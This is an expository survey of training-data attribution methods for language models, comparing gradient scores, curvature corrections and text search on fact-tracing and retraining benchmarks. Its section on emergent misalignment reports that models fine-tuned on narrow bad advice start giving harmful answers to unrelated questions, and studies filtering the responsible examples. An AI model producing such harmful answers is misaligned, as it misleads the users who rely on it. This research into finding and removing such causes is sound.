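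Normalisation also discards gradient magnitudes, which are needed to predict the effects of retraining. Two training examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0.1, 0) have the same cosine similarity with every query, but removing the first shifts the parameters about a hundred times as far. Magnitudes matter less for choosing one good example than for predicting the total effect of removing thousands, as LDS requires.

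The label-error tests leave out most of what retraining tests measure. Self-influence uses only each example's score with itself, so it can't show whether a method correctly estimates one example's effect on another. The accuracy gained by removing 5 per cent of the data measures the combined effect of thousands of images on the whole test set. A method can pick a harmful group without correctly estimating how much each image in it affects any particular query.

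In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues compared the same four gradient scores by both similarity and retraining. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a sentiment task, and on 10,000 examples from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the influence function ranked training examples much like the dot product, and relative influence ranked them much like gradient cosine similarity. They concluded that the Hessian may be unnecessary.

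The agreement may instead have arisen because their influence function corrected little for curvature. They used LiSSA with a large scaling factor to help it converge. The scaling factor acts like a small step size, so it adds implicit damping unless the solver runs for correspondingly more steps.

They also tested whether each score could find training examples that had led BERT to make a particular kind of mistake. Models trained on MNLI often predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. For test pairs that BERT got wrong in this way, the average word overlap within the top-ranked training pair was 0.55 for both normalised scores and 0.43 for both plain ones, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Finding the nearest neighbours in BERT's last hidden layer gave 0.56, so this test also favours methods that select similar examples.

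For the retraining test, they removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples and retrained the model. The table shows how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell when the training examples were ranked by scores computed from the last layer alone.

| Score | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
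| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |

Removing the 50 examples a method chose often had little more effect than removing 50 at random, and removing 500 from SST-2 had about the same effect whichever method chose them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the normalised scores more consistent overall. But when they removed 500 examples from MNLI, the dot product caused the largest fall and gradient cosine similarity the smallest of the four gradient scores. This order is almost the reverse of the one in Hanawa and colleagues' same-class test, though the smaller gaps may be noise because Pezeshkpour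 and colleagues report no error bars for the individual methods.

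## Tracing facts and behaviours that language models learned in fine-tuning

Fact tracing ranks training documents by how much each one contributed to a language model learning a particular fact, such as Marie Curie's place of birth. Researchers often test it on fine-tuned models because they can add facts that were missing from the original model and so be fairly sure where the model learned them. In these tests, correcting for curvature usually improves the ranking, but changing the loss used to compute the gradients sometimes improves it more.

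### TracIn against a text search

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) defined the task and introduced two datasets for it. FTRACE-TREX uses sentences from encyclopaedia abstracts, each sentence labelled with the facts it states. Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or object of each fact, which gave 1.56 million training examples, and trained a model to fill the gaps. They call the examples that state a given fact its proponents. The dataset has 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 proponents each, and the test keeps only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning.

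The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, uses 5,000 invented entities. Each has four written forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", to make matching words less useful for text search.

Akyürek and colleagues judged that influence functions required too much computation, even with Koh and Liang's sampling methods for approximating the inverse Hessian. They instead tested a version of TracIn that scales every gradient to length one, so that it sums cosine similarities over checkpoints. TracIn was also too slow to score the whole training set, so for each query they scored a small set of candidates that always included the proponents.

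"Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data" tested TracIn with different layers and checkpoints, and with gradients adjusted for the optimiser's momentum. On FTRACE-TREX, TracIn was still less precise than BM25, a text-search method. It was more competitive on FTRACE-SYNTH, especially when the queries and training sentences used different wording.

FTRACE-TREX favours BM25 in two ways. First, its queries share many words with their proponents. Second, the pretrained model may almost know a fact even when it gets it wrong, so fine-tuning teaches it very little and gradient scores have little to detect. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. The labels are also incomplete, because a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. The comparison included no second-order score, so it does not show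 whether curvature would have helped.

### Invented facts with known sources

Later benchmarks disagreed about whether BM25 beats gradient scores, and they differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell why. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which changes one property of the training data at a time. They use LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on facts they made up.

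The first task, function bindings, teaches the model that an invented function returns the same invented token for every input. For example, f2 always returns v2. Both names are new vocabulary items, so they can't have appeared in the pretraining data. Another language model generated the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query such as "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrase and a range of inputs that never appear in these documents.

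The second task, routing rules, teaches the model to send items to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Only one of an item's four properties decides the queue. For travel luggage, the rule might depend on whether the item has a red strap. Queries use nouns and combinations of properties that are not in the training documents.

Yu and colleagues varied N, the number of documents that teach each fact, from 1 to 50. In one version of function bindings, they also added a distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line in the query's exact format that ends in the right answer but is about a different function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2".

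The measure is recall. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The following results are for function bindings without distractors, with 50 facts and each method's usual way of scoring.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
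| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The other gradient methods in the main comparison, including SOURCE and TrackStar, stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors cut recall, averaged over N, from 0.59 to 0.06 for EK-FAC and to zero for the dot product and TRAK. BM25 did well because the function's name appears in both the query and the right documents, and its average recall was 0.96 even with distractors.

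Compression explains much of TRAK's sharp drop in recall as N rises. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 as N rose from 1 to 50.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the decline with N. All the models trained for about 1,000 steps, so the model with one document per fact was trained on each document 200 times, and the model with 50 was trained on each four times. Yu and colleagues also report that the number of facts matters less than repetition or distractors. EK-FAC is an exception, since its recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100, while the dot product's stayed at 0.12.

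### Why cross-entropy hides what the model learned

A document's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. A dot product or influence score is therefore an average of token scores, and Yu and colleagues examined the token scores to see what had gone wrong.

Suppose the model gives a training token probability p. Its cross-entropy loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds,

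m = −log(p / (1 − p))

This is TRAK's log-odds output with the sign reversed. As before, the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + eᵐ), so

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of m

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. After fine-tuning, the model may give the answer v2 a probability of 0.99, which multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. A word in the surrounding text with a probability of 0.5 keeps half of its gradient. The tokens from which the model learned the fact then add almost nothing to the document's score, an effect that Yu and colleagues call dilution.

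Changing the query's loss in this way does not affect how a dot product ranks the training documents. Changing the loss on the training documents can change the ranking, because each of their tokens has its own p.

For one routing rule, cross-entropy gave the highest token scores to item names and ranked a document that taught the rule 1,499th out of 1,500. Negative log-odds gave the highest scores to the words "Cedar" and "Birch" and ranked the same document 12th.

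The derivation of the influence function requires the gradient of the loss that training minimised, so using negative log-odds instead departs from it. Near the end of training, a confidently predicted token does have a small loss gradient, and another step on it would change the model very little, so the case for negative log-odds is empirical.

The inverse Hessian can partly correct for the small gradients of confidently predicted tokens. Suppose that moving the parameters in some direction changes the prediction of only one token, to which the model assigns probability p. The gradient along that direction is proportional to 1 − p. The curvature in the GGN is proportional to p(1 − p), the second derivative of log(1 + eᵐ) with respect to m. Dividing the gradient by the curvature leaves a factor of 1/p, which is close to 1 for a confident prediction, so confidence no longer shrinks the result.

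This may be why EK-FAC had much higher recall than the dot product with the usual scoring. The correction can't be exact, though, because most directions affect many tokens. Yu and colleagues also estimated curvature with the empirical Fisher, which makes the estimate proportional to (1 − p)² in this example, so the correction is too large.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens

Their second change is to average only a document's ten highest token scores. This matters most with distractors, because averaging over every token divides a document's total by its length, and the training documents have about 240 tokens while the distractors have about 12.

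Suppose a 240-token document contains the right answer five times, each with a probability of 0.99, and a 12-token distractor contains it once, with a probability of 0.8. These probabilities are close to the averages Yu and colleagues measured for tokens in the two kinds of text. Suppose also that each answer token has a log-odds score of 10 in the document and 4 in the distractor, and that all other tokens score zero. Cross-entropy multiplies the 10s by 0.01 and the 4 by 0.2.

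| Loss and tokens | Right document | Distractor | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all | 0.002 | 0.067 | Distractor |
| Cross-entropy, average of top ten | 0.05 | 0.08 | Distractor |
| Negative log-odds, average of all | 0.21 | 0.33 | Distractor |
| Negative log-odds, average of top ten | 5 | 0.4 | Right document |

Only the combination of the two changes ranks the right document first. Summing the log-odds scores without dividing by length would also work here, with totals of 50 and 4. In the experiments with distractors, the dot product had a recall of 0.85 with such sums and 0.99 with the top ten tokens.

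Division by length also has no effect on gradient cosine similarity, because scaling the gradient to unit norm cancels it. With distractors and negative log-odds over the full document, cosine similarity had a recall of 0.44, compared with 0.05 for the dot product.

### Curvature compared with the choice of loss

Yu and colleagues ran the dot product and EK-FAC on the same models with the same uncompressed gradients, so these results separate the effects of curvature, loss and token selection. The table gives average recall over all values of N in the main comparison.

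| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function bindings, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
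| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On function bindings, changing the loss raised the dot product's recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while keeping cross-entropy and adding curvature with EK-FAC raised it only to 0.59. EK-FAC was also nearly perfect with the new loss, so one can't tell from this task whether curvature still helps once the loss is changed.

With cross-entropy, curvature made a large difference once the score used only the top tokens. Recall with distractors was 0.87 for EK-FAC and 0.14 for the dot product. This fits the idea that the inverse curvature matrix restores some of what cross-entropy suppresses, though other effects of curvature could also explain the difference.

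Routing rules are harder to trace, so the methods can still score differently after both changes. EK-FAC led 0.55 to 0.31 on average, but its lead came entirely from models with few documents per rule.

| Documents per rule | Dot product, both changes | EK-FAC, both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

At 50 documents per rule, the gap is well within the variation between training runs, so EK-FAC has a clear advantage only when the model learns the rule from a few documents, each repeated many times.

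Yu and colleagues also ran LoGRA with and without its inverse on the same compressed gradients. With both scoring changes, the inverse lowered recall on function bindings from 0.98 to 0.92, and from 0.93 to 0.74 with distractors. On routing rules, it made almost no difference (0.18 compared with 0.16). So a curvature correction can reduce recall once the gradients no longer suppress the important tokens, at least when the gradients are compressed.

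Negative log-odds may help less on models that have memorised less of their training data. In the distractor experiments, the models gave the average token in a fact's documents a probability of about 0.99. If the probabilities were all around 0.5, cross-entropy would shrink all the gradients by about the same factor, and switching to negative log-odds would hardly affect the ranking.

### Removing documents and retraining on FTRACE-TREX

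Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model needed the examples that each method ranked highest. They removed these examples for 50 facts in FTRACE-TREX, fine-tuned the pretrained mT5-small (300 million parameters) again, and measured how many of the facts it no longer answered correctly. They averaged the results over eight training runs for each set of removed examples. Even models trained with nothing removed answered only 86 per cent of the 50 facts correctly, so they compared each run with one that used the same seed and all the examples.

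The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. "Usual" means cross-entropy over all tokens, and "changed" means negative log-odds over the top ten.

| Examples removed | Dot product, usual | Dot product, changed | EK-FAC, usual | EK-FAC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 32 |
| 11,522 | 7 | 23 | 30 | 46 |

At the largest removal, the scoring changes added 16 points to each method, and EK-FAC beat the dot product by 23 points under either kind of scoring. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the exact match is partly luck, but the two improvements also roughly add up at the smaller removals. Curvature and the choice of loss therefore seem to correct largely different errors here. Curvature also contributed more, since the dot product with both scoring changes caused a smaller drop than EK-FAC with its usual scoring.

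This result differs from the one for function bindings, where changing the loss was enough for the dot product to catch up. One reason may be that scores on the retraining test are much further from perfect. EK-FAC also had an advantage, because Yu and colleagues tuned its damping on 200 other facts, while the dot product has nothing to tune.

Most of the improvement from the scoring changes came from changing the loss. With negative log-odds over all tokens, the largest drops were 22 points for the dot product and 44 for EK-FAC. Choosing the top ten tokens added only a point or two.

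TRAK improved the most, from 8 to 40 points. It already computes gradients from log-odds, but then multiplies each training example's score by 1 minus the average probability of its answer tokens. Yu and colleagues removed that factor, which had lowered the scores of the examples the model had learned best.

Removing all 11,522 labelled proponents lowered accuracy by a surprisingly small 9 points. Removing the examples BM25 selected, which included 76 per cent of the proponents, lowered it by 15 points, while removing those selected by the modified version of EK-FAC, which included 28 per cent, lowered it by 46. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern with TRAK. A benchmark that counts only labelled proponents as correct would therefore rank BM25 far above EK-FAC, although removing EK-FAC's selection affects the model much more.

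Some of those examples probably taught the model what kind of answer a question needs. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, by 14 points, but hardly affected facts about different relations. Removing the dot product's selection lowered accuracy on the same-relation facts by 8 points. EK-FAC's selection still affected the 50 target facts about three times as much as related ones, but some of its lead over the dot product may come from including examples that matter to a whole relation.

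### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and fact tracing. Only the filtering and fact-tracing tasks directly compare first-order scores (the gradient dot product and a gradient similarity score) with second-order ones (EK-FAC and DataInf). These two tasks also include LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data.

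The filtering task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds conversations in which the user makes an unsafe request and the assistant responds safely. These look much like the unsafe examples, and the attribution methods did substantially worse on this version. Fact tracing also has a harder version, in which Jiao and colleagues reworded examples to reduce the word overlap that helps BM25.

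Jiao and colleagues found that no method did best across all tasks and settings, so neither EK-FAC nor DataInf has a consistent lead. On some tasks, methods that don't use attribution, such as a language model trained to classify unsafe text, matched or beat the attribution methods. Yu and colleagues found that BM25 did worse than gradient-based methods, while Akyürek and colleagues found the reverse. This disagreement suggests that results depend heavily on how closely the wording of the queries matches the training data. A difference between first- and second-order scores on one of these benchmarks also may not hold on another.

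### Tracing misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a general behaviour that no single document states. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples of one narrow kind, such as bad career advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can use this effect, called emergent misalignment, to test an attribution method. If the method finds the examples that cause the behaviour, removing them should reduce it.

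Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this test mainly on OLMo 3 7B, using three sets of wrong advice about careers, cars and education. There is no correct answer from which to compute a loss here, so they built the query gradient differently. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model score how well aligned each answer was. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, and features they share, such as being in English, tend to cancel out.

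After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20 per cent lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each of these experiments, so the differences are unlikely to be just noise.

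EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity on the three datasets. This agrees with an earlier workshop paper by Louis Jaburi and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). Sindlinger and colleagues report that scores using the identity matrix often matched those using EK-FAC in that paper. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues write in *Bergson* (2026) that the workshop paper's filtering reduced misalignment about as much as WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more.

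The near-tie may partly reflect how little precision the test requires, since a method only has to separate the top 20 per cent of examples, which are removed, from the rest. The query also combines 440 answers, so errors that affect individual answers may average out. Paulo and colleagues used cosine similarity as the first-order score in their experiments, and the unnormalised dot product might have done worse.

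Paulo and colleagues used only cosine similarity when they extended the work to ten more models, because the two scores mostly agreed and cosine similarity was much faster. For each model, removing the most influential examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential ones. A model's own scores worked better than scores from another model. On the career and education datasets, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated, although scores from different training runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. For this task, computing the gradients on the model being studied seems to matter more than correcting them for curvature.

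When half the training examples contained good advice and half contained bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

How the query is defined can also matter. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a finding from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) that using the usual loss on a test example tends to retrieve training examples that share general features with the query. Computing the gradient from a measure of the specific trait finds relevant examples more directly. Like using negative log-odds, this changes the gradients in the score but not the curvature estimate.

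### Differentiating through the whole fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning runs are sometimes short enough that researchers can calculate the effect of each training example without a Hessian. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, gives every example a weight and differentiates the final model's loss on the query with respect to these weights, working backwards through every training step. Unlike SOURCE, it doesn't treat the gradients and curvature as constant over long stretches of training.

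Quirke and colleagues included MAGIC in Bergson, an open-source library for data attribution, and compared MAGIC with three other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data and calculated the LDS for 50 queries.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC's score shows that a linear approximation can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly if it follows the actual training run. Most of EK-FAC's error in this experiment must therefore come from simplifications other than linearity, including its curvature estimate and its use of only the final model.

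Sindlinger and colleagues cite these results as evidence that EK-FAC estimates the effect of leaving out one example more accurately than TrackStar does. However, LDS tests the removal of many examples at once. TrackStar also compressed each module's gradients to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used the full gradients, so their different curvature estimates may not explain the gap. Because the comparison omits the gradient dot product, it doesn't show how much either method gains from using curvature.

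MAGIC needs control of the training run, so it can't explain what a downloaded model learned before fine-tuning. Methods that use only the final model avoid this problem, but memory limits how large a model they can handle. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could compute gradient dot products for a model with 72 billion parameters, but the largest model on which they could run EK-FAC had 14 billion.

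## Tracing what language models learned in pretraining

Language models learn much of what they know in pretraining, by predicting text from billions of tokens of web pages, books and other documents. Two studies of this stage compare attribution scores with and without a correction for curvature. The correction usually helps in both studies, but in the larger one, scaling the gradients to length one helps more.

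### What changes at this scale

For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. At four bytes per number, one passage's full gradient takes 32 gigabytes, so storing one for every passage would take about 12 million terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the full set still filled 87 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues had avoided storing training gradients by recomputing them for each new batch of queries, which limited them to a small part of the corpus.

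Compression is a particular problem for second-order scores because the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of entries in the gradient. Li and colleagues calculate that the matrix for a single layer of GPT-2 small takes more than 80 gigabytes even after the gradient is compressed to a sixteenth of its size. Once the matrix has been computed, using it adds little to query time. Loading the stored gradients took 96 per cent of LoGRA's query time, and a gradient dot product has to load them too.

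Pretraining data also spreads each fact over many partial sources. For the facts that Chang and colleagues tested, C4 contains between one and about a million passages that mention both entities, such as a college and its country. Passages that mention only one entity may also have shaped the model's answer, so researchers can't list in advance all the passages that influenced it, as they can for facts they planted in fine-tuning.

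Computing LDS for a model of this size is impractical because it would require retraining the model hundreds of times. Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score for such cases. In their version, the model takes one training step on each of the ten top-ranked passages for a query, and the score is the average rise in the probability of the right answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares the tail-patch score with full retraining and concludes that it is a meaningful substitute. However, the score measures how a passage would change the finished model, which can differ from how the passage changed the model during training.

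### How TrackStar computes its score

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, is the cosine similarity between two processed gradients. It processes the query's gradient and each training passage's gradient in the same way:

G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

Here g is the loss gradient, V holds one number per parameter, P is a random projection and R is a curvature estimate. The operations run from right to left.

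V comes from Adafactor, the optimiser that trained the model. Adafactor keeps a running estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient and uses it to set the size of that parameter's updates. TrackStar divides each entry of both gradients by the square root of this estimate, so the product of their entries for parameter i becomes qᵢgᵢ/Vᵢ. This is an influence function with a diagonal curvature estimate. The division stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score.

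The projection P compresses the gradient. Chang and colleagues group the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and treat the attention and feed-forward weights separately, which gives 16 gradient matrices. They multiply each matrix on the left and right by random matrices to shrink it to 64 by 64, so the compressed gradient has 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 numbers. The gradient has to be divided by √V before projection because projection mixes the parameters together.

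R is the matrix of average products between entries of the compressed gradients, computed separately for each of the 16 blocks. Multiplying both gradients by R^(−1/2) whitens them, so their dot product contains R⁻¹. With R computed from training gradients alone, Chang and colleagues still found that many queries retrieved the same passages, which mostly imitated the wording of the prompts. They therefore mixed in a second matrix computed from the queries' own gradients:

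R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

This λ is a mixing weight, not a damping term. They set it so that the mixture suppresses roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the query gradients, which gave λ = 0.90 for one set of candidates and 0.99 for C4.

Suppose all the queries end in "is located in the following country:". One direction of the gradient represents this template and another represents a particular fact. A query about this fact has gradient (3, 1), a passage that only resembles the template has gradient (1, 0), and a passage that teaches the fact has gradient (0, 1). The mean squared gradient over the training data is 1 in both directions. Over the queries, it is 9 in the template direction and 0.1 in the fact direction, because only one query in ten involves this fact. Weighting the query values by λ = 0.9 and the training values by 0.1 gives mixture entries of 8.2 and 0.19.

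| Matrix used for whitening | Score of template passage | Score of fact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradients only | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Mixture | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The mixture reverses the order, but it also departs from the influence function because R_query, unlike the curvature of the training loss, depends on which questions someone later asks. Any gain from the mixture therefore comes partly from information about the task.

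Finally, TrackStar scales both processed gradients to length one, so the score is a cosine similarity of whitened gradients, like the second version of relative influence.

### How much normalisation and curvature each add

Chang and colleagues tested the terms on 5,415 facts. The candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over all queries. An MRR of 1 means such a sentence always ranks first.

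| Score | MRR | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with V | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with R from training data | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Cosine with V and R from training data | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (V and the mixture) | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52 |

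Normalisation raised MRR by 0.202, and the two ordinary curvature terms added only another 0.029. The tail-patch gains were much closer, at 0.30 points for normalisation and 0.22 for curvature. So curvature helps find sentences that change the model's answer, but does little to help find sentences that state a fact.

V and R overlap because both correct for the typical size of gradients. R raised the tail-patch score more, perhaps because it also captures correlations between directions, which V, as a diagonal estimate, can't represent. The mixture mainly improved retrieval, raising MRR by 0.070 but the tail-patch score by only 0.03 points.

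These gains depend on the order in which the terms are added, because the table adds curvature only after normalisation. TRAK, which has a curvature matrix but no normalisation, gives a rough indication of the effect of curvature alone. Chang and colleagues' first version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.001, although it reached 0.401 when each query had only about 300 distractors. The low score was largely due to using log-odds gradients with a single correction factor for each sentence. When they applied the factor to each token, MRR rose to 0.122, about twice that of the plain dot product.

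That finding seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who improved fact tracing in fine-tuned models by switching to log-odds gradients. The results may differ because the models had not memorised the text equally well. Yu and colleagues' models had memorised it almost completely, but in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the average probability of a candidate sentence's tokens ranged from 0 to 0.4. The few tokens that such a model predicts confidently are probably routine ones, such as the second half of a common phrase, and log-odds gradients would give them more weight.

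Normalisation improves the tail-patch score, which is surprising. For one plain gradient step, the dot product should best predict the change in the query's loss, and a passage with a long gradient should change it more. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that the corrections reduce noise in the scores. Their optimiser, Adafactor, may also explain the improvement. It usually limits the size of each update, so a passage with a very long gradient may not move the parameters much further than one with a short gradient. The effect of a step would then depend mostly on its direction, which cosine similarity measures.

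### Searching the whole of C4

The Wikipedia sentences in that experiment were a controlled set of candidates, but the model was trained on C4. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the search over all 365 million C4 passages, using another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check of 200 passages, this judge had a false positive rate of 13 per cent and a false negative rate of 11 per cent.

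| Score | MRR | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with V | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Cosine with V | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |

Normalisation turns a nearly useless score into a good one here. Without it, long, irrelevant passages often rank highest, because Chang and colleagues sum gradients over a passage's tokens and C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long. The sentences in the earlier test vary much less in length, which probably explains why the dot product did better there.

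Chang and colleagues label the first two rows "gradient dot product" and "gradient cosine", but both include V, which already corrects each parameter for curvature. The rise from 1.95 to 2.11 measures only what the mixture adds to that correction. The experiment has no purely first-order score, so it can't show how much correcting for curvature contributes in total at this scale.

The 8-billion-parameter model might also have scored higher with less compression. In the experiment with Wikipedia sentences, the scores for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters had started to level off at 65,536 numbers per gradient, but those for the largest model were still rising. Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory limits.

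### Why influential passages often don't state the fact

BM25 has about twice TrackStar's MRR on C4, but the passages TrackStar selects raise the probability of the right answer 2.5 times as much as BM25's do. Even Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating a fact raise it less than TrackStar's passages do.

One reason is saturation, meaning that another training step on a fact does little if the model already knows it. Chang and colleagues' results for the Wikipedia sentences show this when they are split by whether the model answered correctly.

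| Sentences used for the training step | Tail-patch, correct answers (%) | Tail-patch, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as stating the fact | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Top by BM25 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Top by TrackStar | 0.69 | 1.42 |

The examples TrackStar selects have 2.2 times the effect of the labelled sentences when the model already answers correctly, but only 1.3 times when it doesn't. So saturation explains only part of TrackStar's lead.

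Other passages make an answer more likely in general. If many questions about a person's language have the answer "English", any passage that makes the model more likely to produce "English" will help with them. In C4, 62 per cent of TrackStar's top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer. For the prompt that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which shares only its form with the prompt. The model also correctly answers that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage is a biography of another man called Alemayehu who is active in Ethiopian politics, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

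Some passages support the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, TrackStar's first passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. This is reasonable evidence for the answer, but a benchmark that counts only passages stating the fact would score it as a mistake. Other results are plainly irrelevant, such as a page about a comics podcast when the question is where Cadillac was founded.

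TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with the number of training tokens. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. If so, the gap between finding a fact's source and finding what influenced the model should narrow in larger models, but it was still wide in the largest one they tested.

### Removing a pattern and training again

Chang and colleagues couldn't check which passages their model had learned from. In a study published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues made that check possible by using smaller models. They trained one model on all the data and a second on the same data without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they inferred that it had done so from the removed sentences, and tested whether attribution scores ranked those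 sentences highly.

The GPT-2-type models were trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Each test of a grammatical rule uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

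| Pattern | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | All data | Pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 |

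Removing the data brought scores on reflexives and negative polarity items close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but hardly affected scores on "there" with quantifiers. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some noisy examples of that pattern, which is easy to learn.

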